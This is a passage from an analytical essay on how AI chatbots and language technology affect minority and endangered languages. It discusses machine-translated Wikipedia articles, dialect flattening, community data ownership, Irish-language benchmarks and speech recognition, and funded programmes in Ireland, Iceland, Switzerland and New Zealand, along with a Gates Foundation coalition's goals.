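Speakers of most languages have less choice than Welsh speakers do. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that over 6,000 living languages lack support across mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and apps. People whose phones have no suitable keyboard for their language will write in another one, whether or not they use a chatbot. It would be hard to tell how much of the resulting loss is due to chatbots and how much to phones.

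### Machine-made articles in small Wikipedias

In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee decided to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. The committee explained in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs and, more recently, tools such as Google Translate had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator, an academic expert on Greenlandic, had to find and delete this text.

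Bad machine translations were only part of the reason the Greenlandic edition closed. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers by the committee's count, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. The committee also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. With a few dozen active editors, the edition could probably have survived the bad translations.

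Programs that handled Greenlandic badly filled its Wikipedia with nonsense, which they could not have done if they had excluded the language. Pressing companies to add languages quickly could make this harm worse.

Other editions also contain many machine-made articles. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) reports that 13.3% of the 889 articles checked appeared to come from bots or from Wikipedia's translation tool. The share was 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles) and 7% or less in most European editions. These shares don't measure quality, since a careful editor can correct a machine translation before publishing it. The researchers also identified bots only by their usernames.

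Bad articles can then make chatbots worse, because developers train language models on Wikipedia. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) filtered all the non-English editions the way developers normally filter messy web pages. This removed a large part of the text, including passages in the wrong language, repeated templates and placeholder articles. Models trained on the rest mostly did as well as models trained on everything, or better, and the gains were largest for the low-quality editions. Developers can therefore undo some of the damage if enough good text remains, though very little would have remained in Greenlandic.

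The cycle repeats if people use the weaker models to write more articles. That is plausible, since contributors to the Greenlandic edition had already moved from experimental translators to AI tools, but it depends on whether anyone who knows the language checks what they publish.

### Flattened dialects and failing services

About 700 people speak Seke, the language of five villages in the north of Nepal. Its dialects can differ as much as British and American English, and it has no dictionary and no agreed spelling. In The Dial's *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (2024), the linguist Ross Perlin uses Seke to explain what a chatbot could do to a small language. English became standardised over centuries, but a company that trained a model on Seke could produce one fixed version almost overnight. Learners might take that version for the correct one, especially as native speakers became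 fewer.

Liu, Hatcher and colleagues (2022) point out in *Not always about you* that software developers usually want one standard spelling, but communities reviving a language often value its variation and may find that standardising the language conflicts with their goals.

@llegra, the Vallader chatbot, mixed in words from other varieties of Romansh, which could flatten the differences between them. Bendel describes no test of the users' own Romansh, so it is unknown whether learners picked up the mixture. He thinks a Vallader chatbot could also support the variety against German and the standard language, Rumantsch Grischun. Schools and broadcasters were flattening dialects long before chatbots, so a study would have to separate their influence from that of the software.

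Errors in public services could do more immediate harm. In Undark, Toma describes online forms in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu whose rigid formatting rules rejected valid surnames, so that people could not register for exams, and registrars in Peru who refused to recognise Indigenous names. Toma argues that AI systems could exclude people in the same way. This is a reasonable warning, but neither example is evidence that AI systems have done so.

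ProMo Cymru's *AI and the Welsh language* summarises the Language Commissioner's advice to Welsh organisations on avoiding such errors. The advice includes testing a system in Welsh before using it in a service and limiting automated translation of official text. Daepp and Slaughter warn that wider access could expose some speakers to more harm than others, because language models perform unevenly on safety tests in different languages.

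### Does exclusion speed up language loss?

The argument that exclusion harms minority languages begins with adults and teenagers doing more tasks in the dominant language because the software works better in it. Children then hear and read the minority language less and may come to see it as useless for modern life. When they have children of their own, some use only the dominant language at home. Every step is plausible, but the usage studies provide evidence only about the first, and they don't show whether better software is the reason people use the dominant language more.

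The last step matters most, because a language without new young speakers eventually dies out. Daepp and Slaughter counted conversations, Misra and colleagues counted AI users, and *Beyond Bilingual* deals with students' choices in a chat. None of these studies measured whether parents pass a language on to their children, so they can't show whether exclusion from chatbots has reduced transmission.

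Researchers could measure this, since language surveys already ask people where they learnt a language. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Our time to act part 3*, for example, reports that 69% of Welsh speakers aged 65 or over learnt it at home. To detect an effect of chatbots, researchers would need such figures for young children from before and after a good chatbot became available, and from a similar community that did not get one.

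They would also need time, because children born since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are four years old at most. In a small language, there may be too few births to detect a change for a long time. Suppose 7,000 speakers have about 70 babies a year, and the share who learn the language drops from 80% to 75%. That is three or four fewer new speakers a year, a difference that chance alone would often produce. Even comparing five years of births before the change with five years after it might not show whether the drop was real.

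Most endangered languages were at risk long before chatbots existed. According to Bendel, UNESCO considered more than 40% of the world's languages endangered in 2010. The Karuk language of northern California has about 25 speakers left after government policies meant to wipe out Indigenous languages. Franco's dictatorship punished people in Spain for speaking Basque or Catalan and kept the languages out of schools. Many Seke speakers have moved from their villages to cities, especially New York. The lack of a chatbot might add to such pressures, but it is unlikely to do as much harm.

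We know more about what produces new speakers. At a nursery for Inari Sámi, a language with about 450 speakers, staff spoke only that language to the children. The nursery produced about 40 new speakers in its first decade, according to National Geographic's *How do you save a language from extinction?*. The programme could hardly expand with just two teachers, so the linguist Marja-Liisa Olthuis started a course to train adults. Too few people could speak the language to children, and a chatbot could help with that shortage only by helping adults become fluent enough.

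### Practice partners

Bendel hopes chatbots can help people practise endangered languages. A learner of Vallader in Zurich may know nobody to practise with, and a chatbot is available at any hour and does not grade its users. He also thinks children might enjoy talking to one. But he recommends chatbots as a supplement to teachers and native speakers, and leaves open whether they can halt a language's decline or will disappear along with the language.

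Perlin objects to chatbots as conversation partners. He thinks language gets its meaning from people who share a situation and intend something by what they say, and a program that predicts text does neither. For him, knowing Seke means having spent time with its speakers, usually by being born or marrying into a Seke family. He would rather support went to recording the language properly and to communities' own efforts to teach it.

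Part of this disagreement is philosophical and won't matter much to someone who wants to practise verb endings before visiting relatives. The practical question is whether spending time and money on chatbots leaves less time with speakers. A pupil who uses a chatbot on the bus loses nothing. But if a village's only fluent young adult with a talent for computers spends two years on a chatbot instead of teaching, the loss could be serious.

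Teachers of endangered languages seem to want some technology but not all of it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 23 of them in four Indigenous communities of North America. All but one thought learning apps could be useful, mainly for repetition and drill, though some pointed out that people would have to use them. All but four thought speech recognition could be useful. One objector thought it helped linguists get funding, took resources away from communities, and was not revitalisation because "it doesn't create new speakers".

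The survey was informal and predates ChatGPT, and a learning app need not be a chatbot. Liu and colleagues write that a chatbot, while appealing, might not be a priority for communities that are still documenting and teaching their language. A Karuk elder they quote had a much simpler wish, for all the speakers to meet at least once a month and talk, so that if one had forgotten a word, somebody else would know it.

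Some people go further and think a poor chatbot is worse than none. The Endangered Languages Project argues this in its advice to a developer who wanted to build a chatbot. Most English speakers notice when ChatGPT miscounts the letters in "strawberry", but someone learning an ancestral language may have no speaker nearby to correct an invented word. If the language has only a handful of learners, each of them matters to its future, and their mistakes can spread. The project quotes Danielle Boyer, who is Anishinaabe, as saying of AI for Indigenous languages that "if it can't be done right it shouldn't be done at all".

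The people who most need a chatbot to practise with are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. A Romansh learner can check a doubtful word in a dictionary or ask one of thousands of speakers. In a community with no fluent speakers left, learners have to rely on written records, and a chatbot trained on those records could fill the gaps with inventions that nobody can identify as false. The case for a practice chatbot is strongest where learners have trouble finding speakers but a project can still find some to test it repeatedly.

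### Who may build a chatbot, and who owns the data

Some Romansh speakers, officials and journalists saw the chatbot @llegra as an intrusion. Bendel is from Germany, and the student who built it has an Arabic name and background, so some people questioned whether they were the right people for the project. Their origins had no bearing on how well the chatbot worked. A fairer objection was that neither of them was proficient in Romansh, and Bendel concedes that this concern was "not entirely unfounded". He replies that somebody had to take the first step and that few advocates of the language were interested in technology.

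The Basque project, kAIxo, met with more refusals, including from the university and the textbook authors. The team had the impression that they saw the research as interference in the language community's affairs. Bendel acknowledges that they may have been worried about AI in general, or unwilling to let a company's model process their texts. The authors' reasons matter because one who objects to OpenAI might agree to help with an open model. Basque speakers on Reddit did give the team feedback on pronunciation, grammar and culture, so the community was not united against the project.

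Liu and colleagues describe a different approach, in which researchers consulted the community first. Two of the team wanted to build a program that splits words of Cayuga, an Iroquoian language with about 50 elderly native speakers, into their meaningful parts. One had known the Cayuga community for years and introduced the other. They asked whether the program would be useful for teaching and started only when community members agreed. Teachers had already found it helpful to mark the parts of long verbs in different colours.

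The linguist then split about 50 words by hand each week, and the programmer retrained the model on all the words split so far. After 262 words, the model's F-measure was about 50 out of 100. They planned to return to the community with results once the score reached about 75. The work is slow, and the tool does far less than a chatbot, but it does a job teachers had confirmed they needed.

When communities refuse language technology, their concern is often more about the data than the software. Liu and colleagues imagine a company offering to make a language-learning app for three communities in return for their recordings and texts. The community with ten million speakers accepts, and the one with half a million says it will think about it. The third, which has a handful of elderly speakers, refuses because an earlier researcher stopped giving recordings back and because the government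 tried to destroy the language only a few generations ago.

The communities are invented, but Liu and colleagues base their recommendations on work with real ones. In their experience, the fluent elders known as Master Speakers want all the data to be under at least shared copyright, which their descendants would inherit. They also want copies, and some want to remove gossip or culturally sensitive material before anyone else hears the recordings.

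The Endangered Languages Project recommends that the community own the training data, the model and the code. It points to OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), a Canadian First Nations framework, and to the licence that the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media uses for its speech tools. That licence forbids surveillance, discrimination and the mining of Māori data. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) reports that developers of Inuktitut software in northern Canada also want the software to remain in community hands, as a protection against malicious uses of AI.

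A licence gives a community grounds to complain or sue, but it can't physically stop a company from copying text that is online. The Endangered Languages Project acknowledges that nothing online is completely safe from theft. Copying is harder to undo once a text has been used to train a model, because the model contains no separate copy that could be returned like a recording from an archive, and removing the text's influence may mean training the model again. Communities that want to be able to change their minds therefore have good reason to be careful before publishing anything.

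The economic argument for open data was that one collection could serve every developer, so a community that keeps its texts private will probably get worse service from the big chatbots. Some communities may accept that, particularly if they want a dictionary or a teaching tool more than a chatbot. The Endangered Languages Project warns that members of a community rarely all agree, and advises developers to find out who has the authority to give permission to use its texts and to withdraw it later.

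Some very small languages may lack a chatbot because their speakers did not want outsiders to build one, a reason the profit formula leaves out. This is unlikely to explain why Yoruba and Oromo are missing from ChatGPT's list, since no single group could withhold a language with tens of millions of speakers.

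## What happened when governments, foundations and communities paid

If companies neglect small languages because they are unprofitable, those languages should do better when someone else pays. The best test would be to compare funded languages with unfunded ones of similar size, but nobody has done this, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

Ireland is a useful case because its government has money and a legal duty to serve Irish speakers, while chatbot companies have little to gain from serving them. About 72,000 people spoke Irish every day outside education in 2022, and nearly all of them can use a chatbot in English.

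### Three chatbots for Irish

Údarás na Gaeltachta is the state agency that develops the Gaeltacht, Ireland's Irish-speaking regions. It commissioned the consultancy EY to study what AI could do for Irish in public services, and Údarás na Gaeltachta's *AI na Gaeilge* (2026) presents the results. At a workshop in Galway in May 2025, people from various public bodies chose three uses:

- A chatbot would answer routine phone calls to public bodies in Irish, at any hour.
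- Another chatbot, Cara (Irish for "friend"), would chat informally with people who have nobody nearby to speak Irish with.
- A teaching tool would hold spoken conversations with pupils and assess their vocabulary and pronunciation.

These services all depend on the same chain of programs. When a caller asks in Irish about the history of an abbey, speech recognition turns the question into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthetic voice reads it out. If the first program transcribes the abbey's name wrongly, the caller gets a fluent answer about the wrong place. EY therefore recommends building one shared platform and then adding the knowledge that each service needs.

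Much of the demand comes from the law. The Official Languages Act of 2003, which parliament strengthened in 2021, aims to increase and improve public services in Irish, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of Coimisinéir Teanga, the country's language commissioner. The state also wants 20% of new public servants to be proficient in Irish by 2030. The commissioner has named the lack of helpdesks, phone lines and interactive online services in Irish as one of the biggest gaps. Unlike a company, an Irish public body has obligations to 72,000 bilingual people however few of them call.

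Even so, EY found no significant use of AI to deliver public services in Irish. It suggests that public bodies struggle to make a business case for software that only a fraction of their users would need. The legal duty had not solved the problem of market size, because other projects still compete for each public body's budget.

EY describes the same problem with Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. It lists a "lack of awareness" among big technology companies as an obstacle, but the reason it gives is that too few people use Irish to justify adding it to existing products. Meeting with the companies could fix a lack of awareness, but a weak business case would need money or a legal requirement. EY's account matches the profit formula, but it reflects what Irish officials told EY, and none of the companies gives its own reasons.

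### A saving of €440,000

EY gives no figure for what the chatbots would cost to build or run. It does estimate that the phone chatbot could save more than €440,000 a year in staff costs. The calculation starts with 72,000 conversations in Irish a day, assumes that 2% of them are with public services, and gives each one five minutes:

72,000 × 0.02 × 5 minutes = 120 hours a day.

At EY's wage of €16.70 an hour, that comes to €2,004 a day, or about €441,000 over 220 working days.

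EY treats the census's 72,000 daily Irish speakers as 72,000 conversations, although one Irish-speaking family might have dozens in a day. The more serious problem is that public bodies currently offer few services in Irish, as EY points out, so a chatbot would save little in staff wages. It would mostly provide a new service, which may well be worth paying for, but the state would have to find the money elsewhere.

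Some people who defend minority languages would object even if the saving were real. Carl Bouchard, Ontario's commissioner for French-language services, thinks a public body should not give minority speakers an AI service where majority speakers get a person, the Irish-language news site Tuairisc.ie reported in September 2026 (*Fainic curtha ag coimisinéirí teanga faoi úsáid na hintleachta saorga*). By that standard, an Irish chatbot would be acceptable only on phone lines where English-speaking callers also reach a machine.

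### What Ireland has bought so far

The largest sums have gone to text and reference works. The Government of Ireland's *Minister Calleary announces €4.9 million in funding for Irish Language digital projects* describes two grants to Dublin City University. Up to €4.01 million over four years goes to five websites, which hold folklore, place names, biographies, dialect recordings and the national collection of Irish text. Another €900,000 over three years pays for eSTÓR, where public bodies share documents they have in both Irish and English. The grants total about €1.3 million a year, or €18 per daily speaker, less than half of what Norway spends on Divvun per Sámi speaker. Supplying text to AI models is only one of the aims, as the sites are also useful to teachers, translators and journalists.

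With steady funding, ABAIR, the Trinity College project whose voices the school chatbot Taidhgín used, made voices for all three main dialects of Irish. *The language communities as active partners in technology provisions* (Ní Chasaide, Ní Chiaráin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team did this because Irish has no standard spoken dialect and people in Connemara would be reluctant to use a voice from Donegal. Companies later released their own Irish voices, built from recordings of people who had learned Irish as a second language. Ní Chasaide and her colleagues think these voices are a poor model for learners and unsuitable for native speakers.

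Much of ABAIR's work began with requests from people a company would have had little reason to serve. Parents and grandparents of blind children at Irish-speaking schools visited the laboratory to ask for a program that reads the screen aloud, at a time when there were only three Braille books in Irish. A blind programmer joined the team and built the screen reader with them. A mother of non-speaking autistic children asked for a device that turns pictures into spoken Irish sentences, and now helps develop it as a doctoral researcher. By 2023 ABAIR's website had about 2,000 visits a day. According to ABAIR's *Speech & Language Technologies for Irish*, the ministry for the Gaeltacht funds the project, which now offers a trial version of a program that holds spoken conversations.

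Text chatbots seem relatively easy to build. Údarás and EY have built a prototype that uses a language model to turn an English-language chatbot into an Irish one without further programming. *Qomhrá* (McInerney, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a bilingual model trained by researchers at three universities in Dublin, Cork and Belfast.

In June 2026 Údarás na Gaeltachta and its academic partners opened a public ranking of how well language models handle Irish, partly to show leading AI companies how effective their products are for Irish speakers (Údarás na Gaeltachta, 2026). A small Gemini model came first, ahead of much larger ones, and Claude 3.7 seemed to do worse than the older Claude 3.5 on many tasks. By the end of the month OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen from second place to sixth because four newly added models all entered the top five (Údarás na Gaeltachta, *Irish-language AI leaderboard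 adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026). A ranking costs far less to build than a model. It may lead companies to work on Irish if they care about their position, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

Údarás also announced that AI models now perform at levels comparable to humans on Irish-language tasks, but this depends on the task. *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,020 pairs of sentences written by fluent speakers, each with one correct sentence and one containing a grammatical mistake. One pair tests whether the speaker knows that "poor girl" is *cailín bocht* and not *cailín bhocht*, because *cailín* is grammatically masculine. Three native speakers chose the correct sentence 90.1% of the time and GPT-5 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had set GPT-5's reasoning as low as possible, and newer models are better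 at Irish, so the gap is probably smaller today.

Speech recognition is much further from ready for a helpline. *BlasBench* (Raj and Conway, 2026) tested 12 systems on two collections of Irish recordings. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words spoken.

| System | Errors on Common Voice | Errors on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
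| Microsoft Azure | 22.2% | 57.5% |
| Omnilingual ASR (best open model) | 30.7% | 39.1% |
| OpenAI's Whisper, all versions | over 100% | over 100% |

Whisper invented so many words that its errors outnumbered the words in the recordings. Omnilingual ASR, which was not built specifically for Ireland, beat Microsoft's commercial system on one of the collections. Systems trained further on Common Voice got 33 to 43 percentage points worse on the other recordings, so a state that tests speech recognition on only one collection before buying it could overestimate how well it works.

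The state has also paid for lobbying. A consultancy contract worth an estimated €40,000 over 18 months included helping Údarás lobby Anthropic, Mistral and other AI companies to develop services in Irish, according to the Irish Examiner's *Údarás na Gaeltachta looking to develop AI for Irish language*.

Progress has been slower than the government hoped. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Plan for Irish Language Speech AI Services by the end of 2026* (2024) promised spoken services in all dialects that would work with any AI product. By March 2026, the goal for late 2026 was a proof of concept at selected test sites. Lack of money may be one reason, but EY describes others. The broadcasters RTÉ and TG4 hold large archives of spoken Irish, but lawyers have to settle questions of copyright and consent before anyone can train a model on the recordings. When Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026) launched the EY report,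 it also said that universities and companies were working separately on the same problems.

### Iceland, Switzerland and a Māori broadcaster

Irish officials have taken advice from Iceland, which has about 370,000 people and started earlier. The Icelandic government planned to spend over two billion krónur, more than $15 million, on language technology between 2019 and 2023, and the programme published its data and tools for anyone to use. Iceland also gained OpenAI's cooperation, which money alone might not have bought. After Iceland's president and a delegation visited the company in 2022, about 40 volunteers helped it train GPT-4 in Icelandic by choosing between the model's answers and correcting them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that an earlier attempt to adapt GPT-3 with 300,000 Icelandic examples had been disappointing.

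The published data will remain useful whichever company leads the market. The volunteers' corrections went into a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, and Iceland can't check how much of their work survives in the newer models. But the corrections reached people through a chatbot they already used, whereas a government's own chatbot would first have to attract users.

Switzerland paid for an entire model. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, the open model discussed earlier, and released it in September 2025. Training the larger version took roughly six million processor-hours, which would cost about $12 million at the $2 hourly rental price assumed earlier, not counting salaries. Its developers found that it translated between German and Romansh better than Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size. Romansh alone could hardly have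 justified the expense. The Swiss wanted a model that did not depend on foreign companies and whose training data outsiders could inspect, and the developers included Romansh in it.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster with the restrictive data licence, asked people to read Māori phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours. The New Zealand government later granted 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years to extend the work. Te Hiku reports that its speech recognition gets about 92% of words right, which is far better than any of Raj and Conway's results for Irish, although the recordings are different. People were recording for a broadcaster they knew, and a foreign company offering the same money might not have collected as much speech so quickly.

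| | What the funder bought | Known cost | Measured result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Text, voices, a ranking of models | €4.9 million for text and reference sites over three to four years | None yet for the planned chatbots | Voices that people have used for over ten years |
| Iceland | Open data and tools, a part in training GPT-4 | Over two billion krónur for data and tools | GPT-5.5 preserves meaning as well as in German | Data and tools; unknown for the work on GPT-4 |
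| Switzerland | An open model | About $12 million of computing at an assumed price | Better Romansh translation than Llama 3.3 | The model and the recipe for training it |
| Te Hiku Media | Recordings, speech recognition | 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years | About 92% of words right | Recordings and software under Māori control |

Voices, recordings and text collections have tended to last longest, because people can reuse them with each new generation of software. A model goes out of date within a year or two, although others can train it further if it is open. Helping to train a company's model has an effect only as long as the company keeps using the results.

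### Why the funded cases prove less than they seem to

Of the five small languages discussed earlier, GPT-5.5 scored highest on Icelandic in the translation test by Burkert and colleagues, followed by Maltese, Dzongkha, Basque and Cusco Quechua. This ranking only partly supports the idea that money helps. Icelandic and Maltese have rich public funders, and Quechua has the least support. But Basque scores below Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, even though the Basque government also pays for schools, broadcasting and language technology.

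The pronoun problem described earlier could explain the order almost as well, since Icelandic, Maltese and Dzongkha have separate words for "he" and "she", while Basque and Quechua do not. Five languages are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

States rarely fund language technology on its own, so its effect would be hard to isolate even with a larger sample. Ireland's budget for 2026 added €23 million for Irish and the Gaeltacht and €5.4 million for the television channel TG4 (The Irish Times, 2025). Those increases alone are more than twenty times what the government spends each year on the two university grants. Children who learn to read Irish at school and journalists who write it for a living produce the text that models learn from. If chatbots get better at Irish, schools and TG4 may have contributed more than the AI programme.

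Languages can have very different amounts of text before any such programme starts. *Goldfish* (2024) reports that one older language model had 71 GB of Norwegian to learn from and 0.01 GB of Quechua, although Quechua has more speakers (7.3 million against 5.4 million). Norwegians wrote most of that text for newspapers, offices and each other, without AI in mind. A foundation that gave both languages the same grant today would probably get a much better Norwegian chatbot, and comparing the two chatbots would reveal little about how well it had spent the money.

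Chatbots got better at nearly every language between 2023 and 2026, including many without a programme, so a government that started paying in 2023 will see progress whether or not its money helped. Funders also tend to choose languages that already have researchers who can write a good application.

A funder could get much better evidence of whether money helps by choosing, say, 40 languages with similar numbers of speakers and amounts of text, then randomly picking 20 to receive data collection in the first three years and the rest afterwards. If chatbots improved more in the first 20 languages during those three years, the funding would be the most likely reason.

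### A goal of 3.4 billion people

In September 2026, the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* introduced a well-funded coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Within five years, they want an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice". They plan to collect open data, measure progress, build tools that any developer can use, and protect privacy and consent.

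The coalition has announced a goal but no joint budget. Over the coming year, its members will work out how to govern it. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), a secretariat will track each member's promises, and the foundation may nudge members to fill larger gaps. A week earlier, the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, but it is unclear how much of that will go to languages. Some members had already started, including Google, which is paying for more than 150,000 hours of recordings from every district of India.

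The Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, says that the barrier "is no longer the technology" and calls for a decision to treat the world's languages as a shared foundation. Judging by exam scores, the claim about technology is close to true for written Yoruba or Swahili, but it is too optimistic for speech. The best systems still get a fifth to two fifths of the words wrong in Irish, even though the language has the support of a wealthy state. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told reporters at the launch that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". More recordings would probably solve the speech problem for languages with millions of speakers, without any new invention. But a language with 25 elderly speakers may never have enough recordings for today's methods, however much anyone pays.

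The foundation doesn't explain how it arrived at 3.4 billion, and neither does CODI (2026), a member that repeats the figure and wants AI companies to test their systems in low-resource languages. Taking the number as given, it is easy to work out how much of the goal depends on endangered languages. Ethnologue counts 88.1 million people who speak one as their mother tongue, according to Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world*. Even if the target includes every one of them, they make up

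88.1 million / 3,400 million = 2.6%.

The coalition could therefore leave out every endangered language and still reach 97.4% of its goal. Even if Ethnologue had missed half of the speakers of these languages, the figure would be about 95%. Javanese alone has more than 69 million speakers, nearly four fifths as many as all endangered languages combined. The 1,431 languages with fewer than 1,000 speakers have at most 1.4 million speakers between them, or 0.04% of the goal.

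India's public language programme, Bhashini, which has also joined the coalition, was designed around the 22 languages listed in the constitution. In the 2011 census, these were the mother tongues of almost 97% of the population. The census also named 99 other languages with at least 10,000 speakers each, which together account for most of the remaining 3%. A minister can therefore call the programme nearly complete by counting the people served, although its original list omits more than four fifths of the languages named in the census.

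Counting people also affects which language a funder would add next. If collecting data and testing a chatbot costs $1 million for any language, that is about 1.4 cents per speaker for Javanese and $143 for Vallader. A foundation trying to reach as many people as possible would choose languages in much the same order as a company that earned the same small amount from every user. The main difference is that the foundation would serve large groups of poor people whom a company would ignore. In Blasi and colleagues' measure, both set τ close to 1.

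There are good reasons to begin with the large languages. Better health information in Hausa or Oromo could save many lives, and the Center for Global Development, an aid research institute, argues that scarce money should go first to data that make useful services possible for large groups. It also warns that adding a language to a list doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the service. A Rwandan mother may speak Kinyarwanda but switch to French words when she talks about health, so a chatbot built only for textbook Kinyarwanda might not work for her. The warning also applies to the coalition's target, because its members have not yet said how well a chatbot must work in a language before that language's speakers count as reached.

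Endangered languages might still gain from shared tools and cheaper methods, as Romansh did when the developers of Apertus included it. The coalition could encourage this by reporting how many languages it serves as well as how many people. It could also set a target for endangered languages, such as working speech recognition for 200 of them. Meeting that target would add almost nothing to the 3.4 billion, and the coalition would have to ask each community whether it wanted the software.
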